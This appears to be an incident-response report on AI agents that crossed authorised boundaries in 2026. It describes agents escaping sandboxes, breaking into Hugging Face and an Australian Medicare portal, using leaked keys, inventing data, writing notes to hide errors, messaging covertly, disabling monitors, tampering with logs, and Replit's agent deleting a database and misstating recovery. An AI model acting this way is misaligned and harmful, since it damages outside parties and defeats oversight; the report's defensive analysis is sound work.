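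Anthropic's September reassessment added a fourth incident. *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four to the same misconfiguration, while noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that the reassessment contradicts the July explanation. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

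The company is cautiously encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped. But this was a single run in a different scenario, and the model had already broken into a real company before it stopped.

### Agents that won't give up

An agent's persistence after setbacks is useful until only forbidden options remain. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account and, it seemed, a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways of raising money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic concedes that going to these lengths was not ideal behaviour, regardless of what the model believed about its environment.

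One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September 2026 followed the same pattern. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a model that needed some companies' earnings figures tried to sign up for disposable email accounts, then searched public code for leaked API keys (passwords that let one program use another) and used one it found. When it still couldn't get the figures, it made them up.

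Agents are more likely to act outside their authorised boundaries during longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that persistence gives a model more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it.

The risk that an agent will act outside its authorised boundaries grows with the number of steps in its task. With a hypothetical risk of one in 10,000 per step, the agent has a 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary at least once in 10 steps and an 18% chance in 2,000 steps. The real risk probably rises faster, because an agent that has run out of permitted options is more likely to try a forbidden one.

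A company can reduce the pressure by making it acceptable for its agents to leave a task unfinished and report why. The stock agent should be able to report that the database refused its login and leave the figures until morning.

### Concealment from the operator

Concealment is a separate cause for escalation because it can turn a small fault into a lasting one. A model's context holds a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task regularly replaces the older text with a summary (compaction). The agent writes this summary itself and then works from it, so an instruction in the summary can influence everything the agent does afterwards.

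Two of the six incidents OpenAI disclosed involved notes that a model wrote to itself. Martin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in development, wrote notes telling itself to hide errors from users, invent missing data and cover up mismatches between versions of its sources. According to Hürriyet Daily News, OpenAI said the model often followed the instructions to hide mistakes.

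The other model, an unreleased relative of GPT-6 Astra, added unauthorised instructions to 27 summaries, including some to disregard its constraints. One described the model as "freed from the roles and identities that bind other chatbots". A model can pick up such a passage from its training text, so the wording is weak evidence that the model has a settled aim. The passage is still bad to have in the context at every later step.

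In two further incidents, agents improvised ways of exchanging messages, in one case through Artifactory, a server where OpenAI stores software. The sixth incident involved the uploaded file. OpenAI said the six reports were individual cases that don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs.

In October 2026 OpenAI agents weakened their own monitoring, and the company had no satisfying explanation, according to the Korea Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*.

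If an agent's reports or actions left the operator with a false or incomplete understanding, staff should treat the event as concealment and escalate it. They shouldn't have to prove first that the agent meant to deceive anyone, and should look into the reason afterwards.

### Replit's deleted database

Incidents often have more than one cause. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write and run code for people who may not be programmers. Lemkin reported on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze when he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it.

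There was no attacker, and the instruction was clear. The environment was partly to blame because it let the agent change live data while it was still writing an application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and promised to separate development databases from live ones automatically. The agent also continued when it should have stopped to ask. Its false statement about recovery may have been the kind of factual error models often make, but a less persistent customer might have believed it and given up on the data.

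The agent later explained that it had "panicked" when some database queries came back empty. Investigators should give such explanations little weight, because a model generates them the same way it generates any other text.

### Grading an agent's action

This report proposes the following grading, which is not a published scheme. The starting level depends on how far the action reached. An action inside the agent's own sandbox (the closed environment set up for its task) starts at level 1, one that reached other parts of the operator's company starts at level 2, and one that reached an outsider's systems or people is level 4. Staff add one level if the action cannot be fully undone, or if nobody yet knows whether it can, and another if the agent left the operator with false or incomplete information. The maximum is level 4. Disabling or evading monitoring is always level 4 because it is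 already an automatic trigger.

Staff log and count level 1 events. Level 2 events go to the response team the next working day, and level 3 events go to the team at once. Level 4 events go to both the team and the board at once.

| Case | Reach | Can staff undo it? | Concealment | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, in the first hour | Operator's live database (2) | Unknown (+1) | False statement about recovery (+1) | 4 |
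| Anthropic, Opus 4.7 | Outsider (4) | No | None needed for the grade | 4 |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Outsiders (4) | No | None needed for the grade | 4 |
| Anthropic, research model | Outsider (4) | Unknown | None needed for the grade | 4 |
| OpenAI, leaked key | Outsider (4) | Unknown | Invented figures | 4 |
| OpenAI, uploaded file | Company data, on a public site (2) | No (+1) | The false citation failed (0) | 3 |
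| OpenAI, messages through Artifactory | Own company (2) | Yes (0) | Messages outside approved channels (+1) | 3 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol's notes | Sandbox (1) | Yes (0) | Instructions to hide mistakes (+1) | 2 |
| OpenAI, the 27 summaries | Sandbox (1) | Yes (0) | No clear deception (0) | 1 |

The second case of improvised messages would also be level 3 if it stayed inside the company. Lemkin could have lowered his incident to level 3 once he had restored the data. For Replit, the incident remained at level 4 because the database belonged to a customer.

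Anthropic's research model gets the same grade as Opus 4.7, even though it stopped on its own, because only the company it broke into can work out what was lost. The file upload is level 3 because a website anyone may use isn't an outsider's private system. If the response team finds sensitive data in the file, the incident goes to the board.

The lowest grade in the table looks wrong, because a model that repeatedly writes itself instructions to disregard its constraints should worry people more than a routine slip in a sandbox. The grading cannot reflect this because it measures an action's effects, while the 27 summaries matter mainly as evidence of what the model might do elsewhere.

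### Harmless crossings and blocked attempts

The best reason to escalate harmless events is that chance or someone else's vigilance often prevented the harm. The malicious code in the UK test did no damage because the maintainer refused it. The same model may also run next week with broader permissions. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July 2026, after agents knocked out its Artifactory server. The company then removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the server and resumed its tests. These steps dealt with the damage but not with the agents' tendency to exceed their authorised boundaries, and the intrusion into Hugging Face began six days later.

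Official definitions now support this view. The US agencies want laboratories to share information about near misses voluntarily, and OpenAI's disclosure framework allows the company to publish a case even if it caused no harm and isn't part of a wider pattern.

Agents can have far too many commands refused for staff to escalate every refusal. Lebanon 24 reports that BeyondTrust's research found coding agents asked to run about 1.28 million commands in four weeks, in response to about 132,000 user requests. If software refused one command in a thousand, a hypothetical but modest rate, staff would have 1,280 refusals to read, or about 46 a day. Most would be minor errors such as mistyped file names. A refusal is also a sign that the control works, and a team that has to explain every refusal may be tempted to loosen its controls.

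Staff can tell most mistakes from worrying behaviour by what the agent does after a refusal. If it stops, asks or moves on to something permitted, it has respected the limit and staff need only count the event. The worrying behaviour is looking for another way to do the same forbidden thing, as the stock agent did with the administrator's password. If 2% of refusals lead to such an attempt, the 1,280 refusals would include about 26 of these cases, roughly one a day, which a response team can read.

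If the software blocks the second attempt too, the team can grade it as though it had succeeded and then subtract one level. An attempt to break into an outsider's system, or to switch off a monitor, would then be level 3 and go to the team at once. The board doesn't need to hear about it that night, because there is no decision that only the board could make.

Two kinds of harmless event should be escalated above their grade. One is the first instance of a new behaviour, such as the 27 summaries. The response team should examine it at once and describe it to the board in the next regular report. The other is a sharp rise in a known behaviour after a model update, since the new version may have learned an unwanted tendency.

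Providers have more reason than deployers to examine these events, because their models run in thousands of companies whose controls they can't see. The retailer might reasonably ignore an agent that tried a second login and failed, but its provider should examine the attempt because the same action may succeed at another customer. The retailer should therefore send the provider a short record of the task, the limit the agent tried to get round, the evidence and the outcome, with customers' details removed.

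## Stopping and investigating an agent that has crossed a boundary

Once staff know that an agent has crossed its boundary, they have to stop it, keep it from crossing again and find out what else it did. OpenAI had to do this twice in July 2026. The first time, staff replaced a server that agents had taken over, then restarted the tests. Within about a day the agents were on the internet again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

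### The attack on Hugging Face

The timeline below comes from OpenAI's August report. Artifactory is the software server that the agents' sandboxes shared.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | An OpenAI team saw the notes and the forbidden internet access |
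| 26–27 June | Made themselves administrators of Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Crashed Artifactory | Responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet through a different flaw and started a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 9–10 July | Broke into an outside customer's application and found 14 working Hugging Face logins | Nothing recorded |
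| 11–13 July | Ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Nothing recorded at OpenAI |
| 16–17 July | Nothing recorded | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began stopping the tests |
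| 20–21 July | Nothing recorded | OpenAI linked the two break-ins, told Hugging Face and then told the public |

The agents in the July attack were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. Some of its 898 tasks may be impossible, and there are 198 that no model has solved. On the message board, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed came from those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they worked on a task.

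Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have worked alone exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

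The investigators and OpenAI disagree about what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, writes that within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs. An investigator who thinks the agents were only looking for answers will check which files they copied but may not check whether they altered the records.

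Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was working out what it could do, and was fairly cautious about it, according to Fortune (2026). Even if the agent meant no harm, Hugging Face still had to deal with an intruder that had administrator-level access.

### Early signals and a late discovery

OpenAI had three good chances to stop the attack, 46, 14 and 6 days before the agents got into Hugging Face.

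The third was the best, because responders on 5 July had proof that agents had made themselves administrators. The responders repaired the server, but the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't heard about the message board that on-call staff had found on 27 June.

IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reads the case in much the same way. OpenAI describes it as a failure of alignment as much as of security, meaning that both the model's behaviour and the barriers around it were at fault. These accounts are compatible, because if a model tends to break out, there is even more reason to act on the first sign that it is doing so.

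The evidence on the early signals comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. Redwood's page for Wijk and colleagues gives a longer period, starting on 26 June. Neither period includes the May notes or the response after 19 July, so no outsider has published a check of who knew what in May or why stopping the tests took so long.

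OpenAI discovered its part in the attack partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own network, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it heard that the credentials were already cancelled. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation, so it might well have traced the attack eventually.

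Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and keys, took control of the machine beneath their sandbox and created an administrator account. OpenAI's new rule requires staff to pause anything they can't clear within 30 minutes. It would have stopped the agents before all of this if staff had known which test to pause, but they linked the alert to ExploitGym only later. OpenAI is now building a tool that can halt tests by type of work, agent or task.

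### Seven steps in order

The order below is a synthesis. It assumes that the agent is still running and that staff know which one it is.

1. Halt the run.
2. Revoke its credentials.
3. Close its network route.
4. Preserve its memory and logs.
5. Look for sibling agents and copied files.
6. Find every outside system it touched.
7. Decide who may restart it.

Staff should halt the agent first because a running agent reacts to the other steps. The furniture retailer's stock agent searched for an administrator's password because the database had refused its login. If staff cancel that password while the agent is running, it may look for another. They should freeze the run rather than delete it, because deleting it may also delete the agent's working files. They also need to switch off automatic retries, or the software may start the agent again a minute later. The drawback of halting is that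 the agent may have corrected only half the stock figures.

An agent's passwords still work after it is halted, and another agent or an outsider may have a copy. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server. They used it to recover the key the server uses to sign access passes, and made themselves administrators again. Cancelling individual passes does not help while someone can still sign new ones. Staff should replace every credential the company gave the agent and any others it could have read.

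Closing the network route limits the damage from anything the first two steps missed. In July, agents planted a program on Hugging Face's servers that kept collecting new instructions from a public page. Halting the agent that planted it would not have removed it, but closing OpenAI's network would have kept other agents on that network from sending it instructions. Fixing only the flaw the agent used is too narrow a response, as OpenAI discovered on 8 July. On 20 July it initially blocked all outgoing traffic from these sandboxes. If nobody knows which run is responsible, closing the route should come first because it affects every run at once, though it also interrupts legitimate work.

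Staff can then copy the evidence before they delete or rebuild anything. For an agent, that includes its context, the notes and summaries it wrote for itself, the files in its sandbox and the exact version of the model. Investigators should be most cautious with the agent's own transcript. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the METR investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, so noze and OpenAI may be describing different records. Investigators should start with logs on systems the agent couldn't write to, and companies need to keep those logs long enough to cover incidents that are discovered late. TechRadar reports that a false tip from one of Anthropic's models to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. A company that deletes its logs after a month would have nothing to examine by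 then.

Responders should look for every other run with the same model, credentials or network access. Stopping a single agent in July would have left about 1,199 others on the message board. By 23 July, OpenAI had reports that everything using that family of research models was off, but on 29 July it found another version running. Searching for copied files is just as tedious. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

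Wiping a server does not remove behaviour that a model learned in training. The agents that started the second message board had trained while the first was open, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised contact. OpenAI eventually also stopped the research model and the models derived from it.

Staff find the outside systems by following the credentials the agent held and the addresses it contacted. The agents' files at an outside storage service led OpenAI to Hugging Face, and staff preserved those files before removing them because deleting them first would have destroyed the link. Without the search, the owners of other stolen credentials might have kept using them. Staff should warn each owner as soon as they identify it, without waiting for a complete list.

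Restarting the agent is the last step. On 7 July OpenAI restarted the tests without an explanation of why the agents had attacked its server. The executive who proposes a restart to the board should be able to explain both the agent's behaviour and the flaw it used. If nobody can explain the behaviour, the agent should be restarted with fewer powers.

### OpenAI's monitoring figures

OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour in July but had not switched them on for its cybersecurity tests. On 29 October it described a much larger, multi-stage system. Probes that use little compute check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions in every case the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest. An investigating agent can then review the whole history. For sensitive work, a final automated check compares the transcript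 with network records before alerting a person.

OpenAI replayed the July records through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, Business Today reports. OpenAI believes staff could have stepped in at that point, "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

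These figures are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August timeline, in which agents reached the public internet at 00:06 on 8 July and first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face at 04:38 on 11 July. An alert 30 minutes after agents reached the internet would have given about 76 hours' warning. The replay may therefore count from a later escape, perhaps on the night of 9 July, when an agent took control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then bypassed the network controls. By then, agents had already broken into an outside customer's application.

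Even if the dates have a simple explanation, a replay by the system's own maker is weak evidence. OpenAI knew what had happened and could improve its monitors until they caught it. It says it improved its searches of past runs in this way, "with the benefit of hindsight". The replay covers one incident, and the published results don't show how many false alarms the same settings would have raised that week. A replay also can't test how staff respond to alerts. On 27 June a real alert reached people who understood part of it and let the test continue.

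A better test would give outsiders the monitors and a large set of runs in which incidents new to OpenAI are hidden among ordinary work. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to have full transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. OpenAI has published no independent check of the replay.

An incident in September is stronger evidence because the monitors caught it as it happened. A model in training found a gap in the network settings and reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. That is far better than the 46 days between the first good signal and the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI chose which case to publish, and nobody outside the company knows what the monitors missed.

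### The action that has already happened

Most of this monitoring runs while the agent is acting or shortly afterwards. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers who build on its models, warns that an action may be complete before the system identifies a concern, and that stopping a request doesn't undo earlier actions.

The July records show how little time there can be to stop an agent. On 11 July an agent sent Hugging Face a malicious file at 04:35. By 04:38 it had confidential data from the server, and at 05:04 working credentials were on the message board. An alert 30 minutes after the file arrived would have come at 05:05, a minute after hundreds of other agents could read the credentials. At September's speed, a person would have been investigating by 04:53. That might have kept the credentials off the board, but the agent would already have had them.

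An action that nobody can undo has to be checked before it runs. OpenAI advises customers to require a person's approval for consequential actions. Its coding tool also has a mode in which a second model reviews risky steps before they run. In preliminary tests, OpenAI replayed runs from July and found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. Like the earlier replay, this one was done by the maker, but the method could at least have prevented the first harmful step. Checking every step would make an agent slow and expensive, so the retailer might hold payments, deletions and messages to outsiders until they are checked, and review the rest afterwards.

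A deployer can't assume that its provider will stop the agent either. OpenAI's automatic stop works only for some ways of connecting to its models. With others, the customer can receive an alert while the agent keeps running, and the system doesn't cover one older interface. A notice that a request has been paused doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped. The retailer's own software has to refuse further actions, save the records and show someone what the agent has already changed.

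### The ten US practices

NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026, three months after the attack. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the most detailed federal guidance on securing sandboxes during tests. The middle column also draws on The Vanguard USA's summary.

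| Practice | What it asks for | The Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Minimal access, single-use machines, approved network destinations, no unplanned contact between agents | Many runs shared one login and one server, which became the message board |
| 2. Readiness | Severity scores, drills, a channel for reports from outsiders, independent auditors | OpenAI was still developing its severity levels in August |
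| 3. Monitoring | A defined boundary for each agent, and hidden markers that reveal an agent outside it | The misalignment monitors were off |
| 4. Secure monitors | People and AI systems attack the monitors to find gaps | On 19 July agents read credentials belonging to a security monitoring tool |
| 5. Evidence | Keep model weights and test environments as far as an investigation needs them | Staff preserved the server's storage on 5 July |
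| 6. Shutdown | Policies for unintended activity, failed controls and monitor outages or tampering | Staff let the test run on 27 June and took over five hours to begin stopping it on 19 July |
| 7. Containment before restart | Check the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown switches | Agents escaped within about a day of the restart |
| 8. Affected parties | Coordinate with them | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the intrusion |
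| 9. Government | Meet legal duties and voluntarily share details with NIST and the NSA | OpenAI's August report mentions no such notice |
| 10. The public | Publish details as early as feasible, where appropriate | Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July |

The practices fit the case well, as expected, since they came after it. Practice 1 would probably have helped most, because agents without a shared server would have had nowhere obvious to leave notes. Under Practice 1, operators also tell each agent where its task ends, information that was missing from the prompt in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

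Practice 7 might not have been enough on 7 July. The agents got out through a flaw that nobody at OpenAI knew about, and a test of the known controls could have missed it. The agencies do, however, tell operators to expect agents to find such flaws often, and to have people and AI systems attack the controls before relying on them. The agencies also want senior leaders to give approval, but this would have added little protection if those leaders knew no more about the message board than the leaders of incident response did.

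TechRadar's contributor finds two gaps in the practices. They address laboratories rather than the organisations their agents break into, and their list of things to monitor omits identity, meaning the logins and tokens through which an agent acts. A laboratory following the list should add identity, because unusual identity-related activity triggered the alert that finally exposed the agents on 19 July.

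The agencies also list incident severity scores as a subject for future work, so each laboratory must decide which events justify a shutdown. The practices mostly limit what an agent can do and don't remove its tendency to look for a way out. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

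### Stopping too readily

The laboratories have since made much larger stops than OpenAI's on-call staff considered in June. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) says its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic wrote in August that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests of its models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

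None of these announcements includes an estimate of what was lost during the pause. An OpenAI employee, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, said that an earlier withdrawal of a popular internal model came "at expense to internal acceleration". A pause can also hinder safety work. While Anthropic's outside tests were suspended, the company learned less about what its models could do to other people's systems.

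The earlier rule for raising an alarm also applies to stopping an agent, with the cost of the stop replacing the cost of a false alarm. As an invented example, suppose that halting one test overnight costs $10,000 and a break-in would cost $2 million. Staff should halt the test once they put the chance of a break-in at 0.5% or more. If they can stop the agent only by pausing all training, at a cost of $50 million, preventing that loss alone would not justify the pause, even if the break-in were certain. A broad pause makes sense when many runs share the same flaw or the possible harm is far greater.

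Early stops are much easier to justify when a company can quickly stop a single run. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that companies that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. If it works, OpenAI's tool for halting particular kinds of test should reduce that risk.

The September pause looks reasonable on this view, because a second escape two months after the first suggested a general weakness in how OpenAI isolated its agents, which repairing one gap wouldn't fix. The August pause is harder to judge because it didn't prevent the September escape but may have helped OpenAI detect it sooner.

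thezvi quotes a commenter who supports voluntary slowdowns like August's but wants the decisions left to people who understand the technology and "can adapt quickly". Laboratories need room for judgement because nobody can write a rule for every new behaviour, but the staff who let the June test continue were using their judgement too. A laboratory can make the first halt automatic and still let the experts decide how long it lasts. They should write down the conditions for restarting on the first day.

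## Telling affected parties and authorities in time

When staff trace an agent into somebody else's system, the owner can't respond until someone tells them. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the July intrusion a week after it happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the company reported this 83 days later, by email, to an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

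### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent questions about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal that the agency Services Australia ran for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The portal published totals, such as national spending on drug subsidies, and was popular with researchers.

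The agent found that, without a password, it could send instructions through the public reporting page and the server would run them. It read parts of the program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the portal to a yard with a fence that wasn't very high, and was concerned that nobody had asked the agent to climb it.

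The government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the dates below come from a report on those documents in Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine, and the last two come from AP. The dates are in Australian time, so the breach is listed as 19 June, when it was 18 June in the United States.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
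| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent got into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, having found it in a review of old runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public inbox for security tip-offs |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Staff saw the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | After the weekend, staff began testing whether the flaw was real |
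| 15 September | Staff confirmed the flaw, graded the incident "low" in impact, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the cyber intelligence agency) and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefed advisers to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister |
| 19 September | Gallagher's team told the offices of the prime minister and several other ministers |
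| 22 September | OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public |

### Whose delay it was

The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. For the first 54 days, apparently neither OpenAI, whose agent was responsible, nor Services Australia had noticed it. OpenAI probably deserves more of the blame for this delay, because it had the agent's records, while Services Australia had only the traces on its server. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Services Australia might never have found the breach without the company's email.

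For the next 29 days, OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach, but the people who could repair the server did not.

The government was mainly responsible for the last nine days of delay, although OpenAI added to them by choosing that inbox. The email sat there for almost 36 hours, and then a weekend passed before anyone tested the flaw. The portal was quickly taken offline, on the same day staff confirmed the flaw. But the news took another four days to reach the prime minister's office, and the grade of "low" probably added to the delay. A briefing paper for Gallagher on 18 September still called the incident low impact.

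That grade was a fair judgement of the damage. Marles said the data was not particularly sensitive, and the government has since published it. But he also said this was the first time an AI agent was known to have broken into an Australian government system, and ministers would want to hear that on the first day. A severity score can't show that an event is the first of its kind. An automatic trigger for any agent found inside a government system would have sent the case to ministers on 15 September, whatever its score.

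The country's AI Safety Institute waited just as long. When one of Gallagher's staff asked on 19 September whether the agency had told the institute, the security chief, Garrett McDonald, said it had not, because the agency had first focused on verifying and repairing the flaw. Repairs should come first, but a short email to the institute wouldn't have delayed them.

The flaw stayed open for 34 days after OpenAI recorded it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about 10 hours, down from two and a half years, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. His figure may be an average over very different cases. Even so, 34 days is a long time to leave a government server open to anyone else who finds the flaw.

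### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI at first attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon gave a fuller explanation to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age reports that staff had wanted to understand more before they spoke to those affected. KBC, Kenya's public broadcaster, quotes him as saying that people saw "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

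That is believable, because the email resembles the reports that security researchers routinely send to inboxes like this one. It describes the flaw, lists what the model did and offers supporting evidence. But researchers are usually reporting a flaw, whereas OpenAI was reporting that its own system had broken into the server. The server's owner needed its lawyers and its minister to deal with the break-in, as well as its security team to fix the flaw.

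Wanting more facts is harder to accept as a reason for waiting a month. Services Australia most needed to know how the agent got in and when, and OpenAI presumably knew both when it recorded the breach. The month of checking didn't spare the government any work either. AP reports that officials weren't confident they knew what the agent had done until the technical briefing on 22 September.

Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same inquiry that the company would report a breach within days or sooner. That is consistent with how it handled the break-ins by its own models in July, although it took longer to discover them than to tell people about them afterwards.

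It isn't clear whether Sam Altman knew about the break-in at an Australian government website when he met Marles, the deputy prime minister. HeadTopics reports that they met about a week before the email arrived, when OpenAI's security team had known for around three weeks. If Altman knew, he didn't mention it. It has been suggested that nobody had briefed him, but this is unconfirmed because the tabled emails cover only the Australian side. A company could avoid leaving an executive uninformed by requiring anyone who prepares them to meet a government to ask the security team about open incidents in that country.

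Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI has since changed its rule and will now notify the affected party even if it doesn't fully understand what happened, then work out the rest with them. He also promised to use more than one channel, so that several parts of a government hear. As evidence that the rule works, he cited a breach involving the state of New South Wales, which OpenAI reported within 48 hours the week before the hearing. This is one case, described by the company while its apology was in the news, but it shows that notice within two days is possible. Kwon credited the speed to new monitoring that raises an alarm during a test, so the case is weaker evidence of how fast OpenAI would report an old breach found in its logs.

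### Searching the old runs

The attack on Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to review its agents' earlier work, and that review uncovered the Medicare breach. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age reports that it covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 dedicated GPUs (the chips that run AI models) and costs more than $500,000 a day. These figures are consistent with each other, since they imply about $3 per chip per hour, which is roughly the cost of renting one.

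The company has now told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents, though it hasn't said how many were break-ins and how many were less serious. By comparison, a security executive counted only about 15 actions that reached outsiders in four companies' public accounts up to October. Estimates of how often agents cross into other people's systems are therefore probably much too low if they rely on public disclosures.

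The rule that every entry into an outsider's system goes to the board at once is also awkward to apply to a backlog of this size, because directors can't usefully take a hundred separate calls. For old cases, staff could send the board a single list, updated daily, that puts cases with a still-open flaw first. They shouldn't delay notices to the affected systems' owners while the board reads it.

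### The German wiki

Another of OpenAI's cases raises the question of what to do when an event doesn't look like a security incident. In spring 2026, its agents took over DSEwiki, a publicly editable site for German software developers, and used it as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in ten years before the agents added roughly 17,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* puts the number of posts at about 18,000.

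Outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective revealed the episode on 4 September, after reconstructing the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers saw signs that OpenAI employees had probably learned of the agents' activity and shut them down. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company's agents had used more than one wiki site as improvised message boards.

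The Next Web relays another Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept quiet while dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation. That denial doesn't address the main complaint, that the company told nobody.

OpenAI said in its defence that it had treated the wiki as misalignment, similar to cases it had already shared, whereas Hugging Face had gone through the usual procedure for a security incident. It added that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web points out that OpenAI had signed a European code with reporting deadlines for serious incidents, but concedes that the wiki fits none of the code's categories. There was no obvious security breach, since the site let anyone post, and nobody suffered harm that counts as serious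 under the code.

The legal gap is real, but it doesn't explain the silence, since no law prevented OpenAI from writing to whoever ran the wiki. In this case and the Medicare one, staff sorted the event into a familiar category, and that category determined who was told. A better test is whether the owner would want to know. The owner of a quiet website would certainly want to know that it had filled up with 17,000 messages between machines. So would the company hosting it, which is the obvious contact if nobody still looks after the site.

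### Deadlines in law

The table lists six sets of rules that can impose a deadline after an AI incident. Five are laws or regulations. The sixth, the EU code, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act.

| Rule | Who must hear, and how soon | What starts the clock | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | Awareness of the incident, and a reasonable likelihood that the system caused it is enough | No practical effect until December 2027 or August 2028 |
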